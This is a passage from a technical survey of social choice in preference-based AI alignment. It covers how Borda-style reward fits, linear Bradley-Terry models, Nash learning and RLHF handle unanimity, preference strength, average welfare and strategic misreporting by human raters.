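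Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda gives the same order as average value if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition is plausible for careless slips, but it does not fit a political answer that half the raters love and half hate.

The standard criticism of Borda is that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This matters more for some questions than others. An answer that most people find acceptable may serve someone asking about a job offer well, but a poem chosen because nobody dislikes it may not be worth reading. Raters can also exploit the rule by ranking a strong rival to their favourite lower than they think it deserves.

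Whether a response is broadly acceptable also depends on its competitors. B's lead over A depends on the comparisons with C. Those comparisons are informative if users might otherwise receive a rambling answer like C. If C appeared only because the developer sampled the model at an unusual setting, beating it should count for very little. A developer who wants the Borda winner for its broad appeal should therefore choose a comparison pool that matches the answers users could realistically get, and merge the near-copies before collecting votes.

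## Unanimity and the limits of a reward that must generalise

The Borda result assumes that every response can receive any score, and a fit with that freedom never overrides a unanimous preference. But a table of separate scores can't be used to train a policy, because the policy keeps producing responses that no rater has seen. A reward model has to score those from their features, so similar responses get related scores. Under this restriction, the fitted reward can violate unanimity, placing B above A even though every rater prefers A.

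### Scores computed from features

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. As in Dai and Fleisig's model, each response $c$ has a list of $d$ features $x_c$, and each rater scores it by a weighted sum of them. Here the reward must be such a sum too:

$$r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c\rangle = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d}.$$

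The developer knows the raters' rankings but not their weights. The aggregation rule takes these rankings and must return a ranking that some single $\theta$ produces. In a language model, the features are the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and $\theta$ is the final layer. The reward is linear in these features as long as the rest of the network stays fixed.

Many rankings are then impossible. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the smallest example, with three responses at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. If position represents length, a positive weight ranks them long, medium, short, and a negative weight ranks them short, medium, long. No weight produces any of the other four rankings. Even if every rater likes the medium response best, which is an ordinary single-peaked preference, the reward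 cannot rank it first.

Adding squared length as a second feature would solve this particular problem, but as responses are added, the number of possible rankings grows much faster than the number a linear score can express. With two features, a linear score can express at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four responses, and at most 90 of the about 3.6 million rankings of ten.

### A fit that overrules every rater

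A more surprising failure occurs when a good linear ranking exists and the fit misses it. Ge and colleagues consider rules that choose $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{a \ne b} n_{a \succ b}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where $n_{a\succ b}$ is the number of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The Bradley-Terry fit uses $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^t)$. Their theorem covers any loss function $\ell$ that somewhere falls below its value at zero and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. For every such loss there is a profile in which all raters prefer one response to another and the fitted reward ranks the two the other way round. In the same profile the majority preferences form a consistent ranking that some $\theta$ could produce, and the fit misses that as well. Sparse data is not the cause, because the theorem gives the developer every rater's complete ranking.

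For example, suppose the only features are scores out of 100 for helpfulness and safety. Of 100 raters, 70 judge by helpfulness alone and rank the four responses below D, C, A, B. The other 30 judge by safety alone and rank them A, B, C, D. All 100 prefer A to B, because A scores higher on both features.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 100 | −0.04 |
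| B | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 0.49 |
| D | 90 | 0 | 1.05 |

The Bradley-Terry fit to all six pairs gives each point of helpfulness a weight of 0.0072 and each point of safety a weight of −0.0052. No rater dislikes safety, but the fitted reward penalises it and ranks A below B.

C is only 10 points more helpful than B and D is 80 points more helpful, yet 70 raters prefer C to B and 70 prefer D to B. Rankings do not record the size of a difference. A linear score based on helpfulness alone would make the gap between D and B eight times the gap between C and B, although the raters split 70 to 30 on both. The linear score fits these shares better by treating the low safety of C and D as a merit. The comparison of A with B is evidence against this, but the two responses are so alike that it has little effect on the fit. The fit ranks B above A, against the raters' unanimous preference, because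 forcing a tie would raise the total loss by about half a per cent. If each response could be scored independently of its features, the same data would put A well above B, because their Borda scores are 0.53 and 0.20.

A gap of 0.04 is small, but the weights also apply to responses outside the data, where the differences can be larger. For example, a new response E might have 30 points for helpfulness and 60 for safety. Every rater would prefer E to C because it has 10 more points on one feature and 50 more on the other, but E's score is 0.19 lower than C's. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, policy training would multiply the odds of C against E by more than six.

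The proof by Ge and colleagues works in much the same way. Three responses on which the raters disagree determine the weights, and near-copies of them then supply a pair on which everyone agrees and the weights are wrong. (Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector. Correcting it leaves the theorem standing.)

### Why disagreement limits the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on how large the fitted weights can grow. When raters disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large score gap in either direction, so the fit cannot scale up its weights until it satisfies every comparison. It has to put its limited weight where that reduces the loss most, which favours directions in which responses often differ, or differ by a lot.

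They show that an explicit limit on the weights can cause the problem even with one rater. In a version of their example, the rater has weights (0.5, 1), and the responses have features $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,0)$ and $c=(-0.1,\,0.1)$. The rater values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so ranks them $a, c, b$. If $\theta$ must have length 1, the Bradley-Terry fit is roughly (0.998, 0.055). These weights correctly rank $a$ above both $b$ and $c$ by a wide margin, but they give $c$ a score of about −0.09, which puts it below $b$.

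This account suggests that if a developer's sampled responses differ mainly in length and formatting, those features will dominate the fit. A small improvement in accuracy that every rater notices may then raise a response's reward only slightly, or even lower it.

Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to constitutions by treating each principle as a rater who judges which response follows it better. This reading is natural because three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness will often favour the same response, whereas 100 people rarely all agree. It is also hard to think of a reason to prefer a response that does worse on every principle.

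### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues prove that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting recovers the majority ranking whenever a linear score can express one. They also prove that no linear rule that uses only the winner of each pair can guarantee unanimity, because such a rule treats a vote of 100 to 0 like one of 51 to 49. When no linear score can express the majority ranking, the fitted ranking must contradict the majority on at least one pair, and the rule has no information about which majorities were unanimous.

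Their remedy, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, is a procedure for filling the positions in the ranking one at a time:

1. Count how many majority contests each response wins, which is its Copeland score.
2. Exclude every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.
3. Among the responses that some remaining linear ranking places first, put the one with the highest Copeland score in first place.
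4. Fill second place in the same way, given the first, and continue to the bottom.

For the four responses above, the rule gives the ranking D, C, A, B, which respects the unanimous preference for A over B. The rule also follows the majority ranking whenever a linear score can express it, gives first place to any response that more than half the raters rank first, and never demotes a winner because a rater has moved it up. A computer can find the ranking by solving linear programs (problems of minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints), and the number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses.

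The second step works only if at least one linear ranking remains. Ge and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that every rater's own ranking is linear in the features. A rater's ranking cannot contradict a preference that all raters share, so it always remains. If length is the only feature and all raters like medium length best, the assumption fails and the procedure has no ranking to return. Nasipuri and colleagues add that a developer could test the assumption only by collecting complete rankings.

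Recording errors can also hide unanimity. Suppose 100 raters all prefer A, but each records the opposite preference one time in 50. The chance that all 100 record A is then 13%, and in the other 87% of cases the data show an ordinary majority. A developer would have to count something like 95% agreement as unanimous, and the proof that a suitable ranking exists would no longer apply.

### More flexible rewards and more even data

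Unanimity can fail even when the reward is more flexible than a weighted sum. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the raters linear, let the reward be a polynomial in the features, and showed that failure is possible at any fixed degree $k$ with three raters and $k(k+1)+2$ responses. That is four responses for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic one and 112 at degree 10. A polynomial of fixed degree has a fixed number of coefficients, and enough disputed comparisons will determine them all, leaving none to adjust for a pair of close responses on which the raters agree.

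They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, when the parameters must stay within a suitable finite bound. For each network size, there is some dataset on which the fit fails, but a given network may still fit the data a developer actually has. The number of responses in the construction grows with the cube of the width, reaching about 1.5 billion for a layer of 1,000 units.

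Changing the data works better, at least in theory. If the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and are all the same size, no direction can dominate the fit by being more common or larger. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable further assumptions, a linear reward then respects unanimity, even for pairs outside the training data, though it may still fail to match the majority ranking. Real responses are not spread this evenly, because a language model's answers to one prompt vary far more in some ways than in others. A developer could get closer to an even spread by choosing or reweighting comparisons so that differences in response length do not outweigh all the others.

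### Measuring the departure from linearity

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and ask how far a reward must depart from linearity to satisfy the conditions. They add a separate correction, or slack, to each response's score:

$$r_{\theta,\varepsilon}(c) = \langle\theta, x_c\rangle + \varepsilon_c.$$

A linear program then finds the smallest total slack $\sum_c |\varepsilon_c|$ that lets the preferred response in every unanimous pair score higher by at least a chosen margin $\eta$. It applies the same constraint to the majority pairs that remain after dropping enough to break any cycles. In the example on a line, a weight of 1, with a slack of 1.001 on the middle response, gives scores of 0, 2.001 and 2, so the middle response ranks first. A solution exists for any set of rater rankings.

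The slack only corrects the rewards of old responses, so a deployed reward model must score new ones with $\theta$ alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore use a second program that also penalises the linear part for each comparison where it falls short of the margin, and they compare the resulting $\theta$ with a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

Their real data came from 2,710 groups of five people, each of which ranked four statements that a language model had written about a discussion topic. They sampled 500 of these topics and used a ready-made text encoder to turn each statement into 768 features. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed 17.51% of the majority and unanimous preferences, and the new method reversed 1.39%. They call this a 16.12% reduction, but it is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or 92% in relative terms.

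The improvement is less secure than it looks, because they counted violations on the same comparisons they had used for fitting and reported no test on new statements. Four ranked statements impose three successive inequalities, so 500 topics impose 1,500, and 768 adjustable weights leave a lot of room to fit these particular rankings. When the researchers compressed the features, most of the advantage disappeared:

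| Number of features | All reversals, Bradley-Terry | All reversals, new method | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

With 150 or 500 features, the Bradley-Terry fit broke unanimity less often than the method designed to protect it. The comparison at 768 features may also be unfair to Bradley-Terry, because both methods had to keep every weight between −1 and 1. That limit matters little to the unanimity method, a program that needs a margin of only 0.00001, but it can keep Bradley-Terry from producing the large score gaps it needs to match large majorities.

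Even so, a Bradley-Terry fit that reverses 2 to 8% of unanimous preferences on its own training data shows that the problem also occurs outside specially built examples. But each of these unanimous preferences came from a panel of five people. If a population splits 60 to 40 between two statements, five random members will all choose the less popular one about 1% of the time, so a reward model that matches the population's majority preference must sometimes reverse a unanimous panel's preference.

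### Information lost and conflict exposed

Richer features might help where the features cause the problem. But Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that they also create another problem, because a representation that distinguishes more responses also reveals more of the conflict between raters.

They measure a reward model by its excess loss, which is its average logistic loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every pooled win probability $P$. Let $\phi$ be the features, and let $\tilde P_\phi(y \succ y')$ be the average of $P$ over all pairs that have the same features as $y$ and $y'$. The excess loss then splits exactly into two parts:

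$$L(r) - L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P \,\|\, \tilde P_\phi\big)}_{\text{embedding loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde P_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big)}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The first part is the loss from features that give different responses the same description. The second is the loss that remains because no single score can match even the averaged probabilities, for instance when they contain a Condorcet cycle.

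The balanced three-way cycle, in which each response beats the next by two thirds to one third, shows both. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, the best score is a three-way tie, and the agreement cost is 0.057 for each comparison of two different responses. If the features do not distinguish A from C, half the raters on average prefer this merged response to B, since two thirds prefer A to B and one third prefers C to B. All the averaged probabilities are then even, so a tie matches them perfectly and the agreement cost falls to zero. But the embedding loss rises to 0.057, so merging A and C hides the conflict without improving the predictions.

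Dong and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human preferences between chatbot answers in multi-turn conversations). They represented the items with pretrained text encoders and varied the number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

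They conclude that the largest representation can be a poor choice, but the split does not imply this. If the finer features contain all the information in the coarser ones, any score that uses the coarse features is also available with the fine ones, so the best achievable total cannot rise. Where the measured total did rise, there must be another cause. Perhaps the procedure fitted the larger model poorly, or the finer features did not contain the earlier ones. A developer who sees the agreement cost increase learns something about the raters, but that increase alone is not a reason to discard features.

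### Deep reward models

Most of these results assume that the features are fixed and only the weights vary. Training a reward model end to end adjusts the whole network, so the features change too. In the helpfulness and safety example, the network could learn a feature that separates C from B without penalising safety, and the fit would no longer need to sacrifice A. A large network trained on a modest number of comparisons may be able to give the responses in its training data almost any scores, in which case it behaves more like the unrestricted fit, which respects unanimity.

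That reassurance covers only responses that raters have compared. The theorem about unrestricted scores does not apply to a new response, whose score depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar. The theorems about linear rewards do not prove that such a network will fail, but they do show how a linear reward can. A feature that happens to accompany disputed choices gets the wrong weight, which then distorts scores in cases where nobody disagrees. Adding layers does not obviously prevent this.

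Dong and colleagues also prove that training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to produce a good balance. Their model repeats the whole cycle, with each round shifting the responses towards those that scored well, and it stops changing only when all remaining responses have the same score. This is almost inevitable without a penalty for drift, since any difference in score would shift the responses again. The result is therefore more relevant to many rounds of retraining than to a single round that keeps the policy near its starting model.

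The experiments by Nasipuri and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues both used pretrained encoders, so they don't show how often a reward model trained end to end reverses a unanimous preference. A developer could measure this by setting aside prompts before training, having a large panel compare new responses to them, and counting how often the reward model contradicts a nearly unanimous verdict. The test should include pairs that differ greatly in length or style, where a misplaced weight would do the most damage.

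## Strength of preference and average welfare

A reward model that respects every unanimous preference can still choose badly when raters disagree, because comparisons do not directly record how much anyone cares. Suppose the aim is to choose the response with the highest average utility, where a rater's utility for a response measures how good it is for that rater. In the original job-offer example, 55 raters ranked A over B over C, and 45 ranked B over C over A. Both sets of utilities below, on a scale from 0 to 1, fit these rankings.

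| Utilities | A, firm | B, balanced | C, rambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 45 care more: utility for the 55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The 45 care more: utility for the 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **The 45 care more: average** | **0.55** | **0.945** | **0.225** |
| The 55 care more: utility for the 55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The 55 care more: utility for the 45 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **The 55 care more: average** | **0.91** | **0.505** | **0.405** |

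B is far better on average if the 45 care more about the choice between A and B, and A is far better if the 55 do. A rule that uses only rankings must give the same result in both cases. Borda picks B here, which gives only 55% of the best available average when the 55 care more. Majority rule picks A, which gives 58% when the 45 care more. Tossing a coin between A and B would guarantee about 78%, although it ignores the raters' views on the two.

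### Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities

The best-known argument for caring about the average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which suits language models, since a policy is a lottery over responses. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on learning from raters who differ, gives these premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
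2. The group's preferences obey the same axioms and treat everyone symmetrically.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group must then rank lotteries by the sum of individual utilities. To see why, note that by the third premise the group's value for a lottery depends only on the list of individual utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of two utilities, and it gives the group the average of two values. Only a weighted sum plus a constant turns averages into averages in this way, and symmetry makes the weights equal. (The weights are positive if the group also prefers whatever everyone prefers.)

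The standard objection is that we cannot compare utilities between people. A person's choices among lotteries determine their utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. When the 55 care more, A has the higher average utility. If we multiply the utilities of the 45 by six, B has the higher average, yet each of the 45 still makes the same choices. Harsanyi's symmetry premise therefore applies only after someone has put everyone's utilities on a common scale. Restricting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 limits each rater's influence, but it does not establish who has more at stake.

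Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, arrive at the average by a different argument. They divide raters into types, each with its own reward function, and point out that comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Adding 3 to all of one type's rewards therefore leaves the data unchanged. It also leaves the ranking of responses by average reward unchanged, because every average rises by the same amount. But it can change the ranking if the objective is to maximize the reward of the worst-off type. Suppose type G values two responses at 1 and 3, and type H values them at 3 and 0. The lowest reward is 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, so the first ranks higher. If we add 3 to H's rewards, the lowest rewards become 1 and 3, and the second ranks higher.

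Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant avoids this problem. They choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification. The proof narrows the options for a developer who has only comparisons, but it again relies on a common scale, because it assumes that every type turns differences in reward into choices in the same way.

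### What inconsistent choices reveal

If raters always chose the response they preferred, their choices would contain no information about strength. Real raters sometimes contradict themselves. If they do so more often when the choice is close, the rate of contradiction measures how close it was. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this in by giving each rater $i$ a separate Bradley-Terry model:

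$$P_i(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,[u_i(y)-u_i(z)]\big), \qquad 0 \le u_i \le 1.$$

The temperature parameter $\eta$ sets how reliably raters pick the response with the higher utility. (Gölz and colleagues write it as $\beta$, the letter used above for the weight of the drift penalty.) A higher value means less noise, although the name suggests the opposite. At $\eta = 5$, a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, but when the utilities differ by only 0.1, the rater picks the better response in just 62%.

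In the job-offer example with $\eta = 5$, raters choose A over B in 35% of comparisons if the 45 care more, and in 67% if the 55 care more. Perfectly consistent raters would choose A 55% of the time in both cases. Borda and majority voting would both pick the response with the higher average if applied to the noisy comparisons.

But slips may have little to do with strength of preference. A tired rater may slip on matters they care about, while a careful one may choose consistently even when their preference is very mild. Using one $\eta$ for all raters treats consistency as strength, so the careful rater counts for more. This may be a poor way to compare strength of preference between people.

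### Why pooled comparisons do not identify the average

If one rater with stable utilities judged the same pair many times independently, we could infer the gap in utility from the log-odds of their choices. Pooling destroys this information. Suppose 20% of raters value response X at 1 and Y at 0, while the other 80% value Y at 0.1 and X at 0. With $\eta = 5$, the pooled comparisons split almost evenly, and a tiny adjustment to the 0.1 would make the split exact. Yet X is worth 0.2 on average and Y only 0.08. If we swap the two responses, so that 20% love Y and 80% mildly prefer X, the comparisons still split evenly but Y is now the better response. More anonymous comparisons of X and Y cannot distinguish the two populations.

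This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A gap of 1 is ten times a gap of 0.1, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from one half, so strong preferences count for too little. If the curve were a straight line, the pooled win probability would depend only on the average gap, and the problem would disappear. Halpern and colleagues explain that welfare is unidentifiable for any nonlinear curve. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version for rankings by average reward. With at least two responses, two types of rater and a continuous model of choice, anonymous comparisons cannot identify the ranking.

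Noisier raters can produce a better result. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types of rater have average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4 for three responses. DPO, which ranks responses by Borda score as a reward model does, initially puts the response averaging 4.5 first. Halving the raters' sensitivity to differences in reward moves the response averaging 5 above it, because smaller effective differences keep the choices on the straighter part of the curve.

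In another of their examples, one third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium-length ones.

| Summary | Fans of long | Fans of short | Slight preference for medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average welfare, but it narrowly wins under Borda because raters choose it over each alternative in 50.3% of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues describe this as promoting mediocrity, which is the standard complaint about Borda. Defenders of such compromises appeal to fairness between raters, not to average welfare.

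They also looked for such reversals in Pew Research Center opinion surveys, treating the answer options as responses and estimating each political group's reward for an option from how often the group chose it. When people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, Borda ranked "not too likely" highest, although it was no group's first choice, while average reward was highest for "not at all likely". People were describing their own plans, so this shows that realistic numbers can produce a reversal, but not that pooling made anyone worse off.

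In a wider check of 1,519 Pew questions, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* found that changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136, even though true average reward does not depend on sampling. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

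### How much welfare can a rule lose?

A rule that cannot find the best response may still find a good one. Distortion measures the worst case. Write $U(\pi)$ for the average utility that a policy $\pi$ gives the population. The distortion of a training method is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})},$$

with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method always delivers at least half of the best achievable average, and that some population brings it down to about half.

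The traditional results, which assume perfectly consistent raters, are bleak. With $m$ responses, even the best randomised rule has a distortion that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt m$, and Borda's is infinite. Gölz and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry noise leads to limits that do not depend on $m$. The central quantity in their results is

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

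which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. If each rater supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below $D(\eta)$ once there are many responses. Nash learning, which trains a policy to hold its own against its strongest opponent, achieves exactly this. RLHF does worse. Without a drift penalty its distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$ and, for large $\eta$, at least about $\eta$.

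| $\eta$ | How often a rater picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof for Nash learning traps the logistic curve between straight lines. Its slope is steepest at zero, where it equals ¼, and its average slope from 0 to $\eta$ is $(\sigma(\eta)-\frac12)/\eta$. The ratio of these slopes is $D(\eta)$. Because the bounds are linear, averaging them over raters gives a bound in terms of average utility. The Nash policy at least ties with every alternative, including the policy $\pi_{\text{best}}$ that maximises average utility, and this implies

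$$0 \le \tfrac14\,U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) - \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}\,U(\pi_{\text{best}}).$$

Rearranging gives the stated limit. $D(\eta)$ appears squared because the bounds are used twice in the argument for RLHF, once to compare the Borda winner with the comparison pool and once to compare the pool with the best response.

Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee if raters pick the worst response over the best 1% of the time. A policy that meets this guarantee could still deliver only 43% of the achievable average welfare. But the guarantee covers every possible population, and most will be less difficult than the worst case. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, which comparisons cannot determine.

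The population that forces this loss resembles the one with X and Y. A small minority values one response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority gets a tiny benefit from each of the other responses. The group sizes make every comparison an even split, so no rule can identify the minority's response, although it has the highest average welfare. After a slight change to the population, that response loses every majority contest but still has the highest average. Even if each rater answers several questions, a rule can beat $D(\eta)$ only if it sometimes gives such a response more than an equal share of the probability. Many people would reject a voting rule that did so, but maximising average welfare sometimes requires it.

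### How the drift penalty can increase the loss

RLHF normally keeps the policy near its starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that, under this constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$ when raters mostly compare responses that the starting model rarely gives.

Suppose 95% of raters value three responses P, Q and R at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 5% value Q at 1 and the others at 0. Let $\eta = 4.6$, and let R make up 98% of the comparison pool, with P and Q at 1% each. Raters choose P over Q 68% of the time, but the data contain few comparisons between the two. Most of their comparisons are with R, which Q beats 5.9% of the time and P only 4.8%, because the minority strongly prefers Q to R. The reward model therefore scores Q above P.

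This would not matter if the policy could move to R, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model almost never produces R and produces P and Q equally often. A limit on drift from that model then restricts the policy mostly to P and Q. It moves towards Q, whose average utility is 0.05, even though P's is 0.19. With a higher $\eta$, the same construction works with a much smaller minority, so the loss grows quickly.

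Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares P with Q directly. Its limit of $D(\eta)$ holds for any starting model, penalty strength or mix of comparisons. RLHF can have unlimited distortion if the developer chooses the two responses in each pair together instead of drawing them independently. But the analysis of Nash learning considers one prompt at a time and assumes that the preference model eventually learns every pairwise share correctly. The guarantee is weaker in practice, where there are millions of possible responses and few comparisons for each.

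### The 2026 reply on RLHF

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the starting model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the earlier team, answered this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They study RLHF with clipped rewards, which cannot go beyond a set limit, and attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison pool and the starting model, not to RLHF itself.

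Their bound depends on $B$, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is of order $\eta B$, up to logarithmic factors. Because of the logarithm, $B$ can stay small even when the ratio is large. If a response is a thousand times as common in the comparison pool as in the starting model, $B$ must be at least about 7, and if it is a million times as common, about 14. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order $\eta$, the best possible apart from a constant factor.

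The two results are compatible because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch and do not clip the rewards, while Oko and colleagues clip them and measure how the loss depends on the mismatch. A developer who asks raters to compare fresh samples from the model about to be trained is close to the favourable case, but one who reuses a public dataset of other models' answers may be far from it. Neither result shows that RLHF finds the response with the highest average welfare, and a constant factor that theorists ignore could matter a great deal to users.

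### What richer questions recover

Asking each rater to compare X and Y three times would help show which side feels more strongly. Two independent judgements show only how much raters differ, because raters repeat their first answer 62% of the time whichever response the minority loves. With three judgements, 24% of raters in the original population would choose X every time and 19% would choose Y every time, and these figures would swap if the two responses swapped roles. This works only if raters judge afresh each time, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it.

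Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how much the reward gap varies between raters, and add a correction for this to DPO. The correction is an approximation, and as the example with X and Y shows, variation alone does not always determine the ranking. They also consider a much richer dataset in which one rater of every type judges every pair. With equally common Bradley-Terry types, the odds that a panel unanimously prefers $y$ to $z$, as against unanimously preferring $z$, are

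$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u},$$

where $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s reward for $y$ minus its reward for $z$. The unanimous panels therefore reveal the sum of the gaps, and with it the average.

For X and Y, such a panel would have one member who loves X and four who mildly prefer Y. Panels would agree unanimously on X 20 times as often as on Y, so the method would correctly identify X as better. But only about 2% of panels would be unanimous, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and is sure to find the right answer must discard every split panel. To use all the data, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which takes more training and requires knowing the types.

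Changing what raters are asked can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that in models where utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, two comparisons per rater can identify the whole distribution of rater types, under mild conditions. However, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) find in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when each rater gives a limited number of answers, binary comparisons do not identify raters' preferences, even with infinitely many raters. They find that rankings of three or more responses do, even incomplete ones. The number of questions needed therefore depends on how one models the raters' choices.

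Halpern and colleagues also describe a result that, under suitable conditions, asking people to pick the best of three responses gives essentially complete identification. This takes little more effort than a pairwise comparison, and the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues already asked people to choose among four responses. Such data may contain information about strength of preference that developers lose when they break each choice into pairs.

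Response times are even easier to collect, because a rating website can record them without asking raters anything extra. Halpern and colleagues note that they can carry information about strength of preference that the label omits. A quick choice may mean that the rater found one response clearly better, but it may also mean that the responses were short or that the rater barely read them. A developer would have to separate these effects before treating speed as a measure of strength. Economists have studied a more demanding method, in which people pay according to the strength they report.

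## Honest reporting by raters

The results so far take raters at their word. But a rater who knows that the comparisons will shape a chatbot may get a better chatbot by reporting something other than their real preference. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain in this way. Let $f$ be the rule, $R_i$ rater $i$'s true preferences, $R_i'$ any other report, and $R_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else. Strategyproofness requires

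$$u_i\big(f(R_i, R_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(R_i', R_{-i})\big)$$

for every rater and every combination of reports, where $u_i$ is the rater's utility, or expected utility if the rule uses chance. The condition is demanding because honesty has to be the best choice whatever the others report. In return, raters never need to guess what the others will do.

### How Borda scores reward lying

The standard fit ranks responses by Borda score, and the Borda count is not strategyproof. In the original job-offer example, the balanced answer B comes first if everyone is honest. The 55 raters who prefer the firm answer A can make A win by claiming that the rambling answer C is better than B. The other 45 can also lie by moving C to the top of their ranking.

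| Report of the 55 | Report of the 45 | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | B, C, A (honest) | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 | B |
| A, C, B | B, C, A (honest) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | A |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.725 | C |
| A, B, C (honest) | C, B, A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |

In every row, one group would do better by switching to its other report, so none of these outcomes is stable. If both groups lie, the model gives the rambling answer, even though all 100 raters prefer B.

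A wins only if at least 36 of the 55 falsely rank C above B, so a single rater can change the winner only if 35 others are already lying.

### What the impossibility theorems leave

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved, in 1973 and 1975, that almost every rule sometimes lets a rater gain by misreporting their preferences. If a rule picks one winner for every profile of rankings, and at least three options can win, it can be strategyproof (no rater ever gains by misreporting) only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks the same rater's favourite.

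*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses an older idea that helps to explain why. A rater's menu is the set of outcomes they could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each rater their favourite item from their own menu. Borda fails this test if we treat the 55 as one rater. When the 45 report honestly, the menu of the 55 contains both A and B, but an honest report gets them B even though they prefer A.

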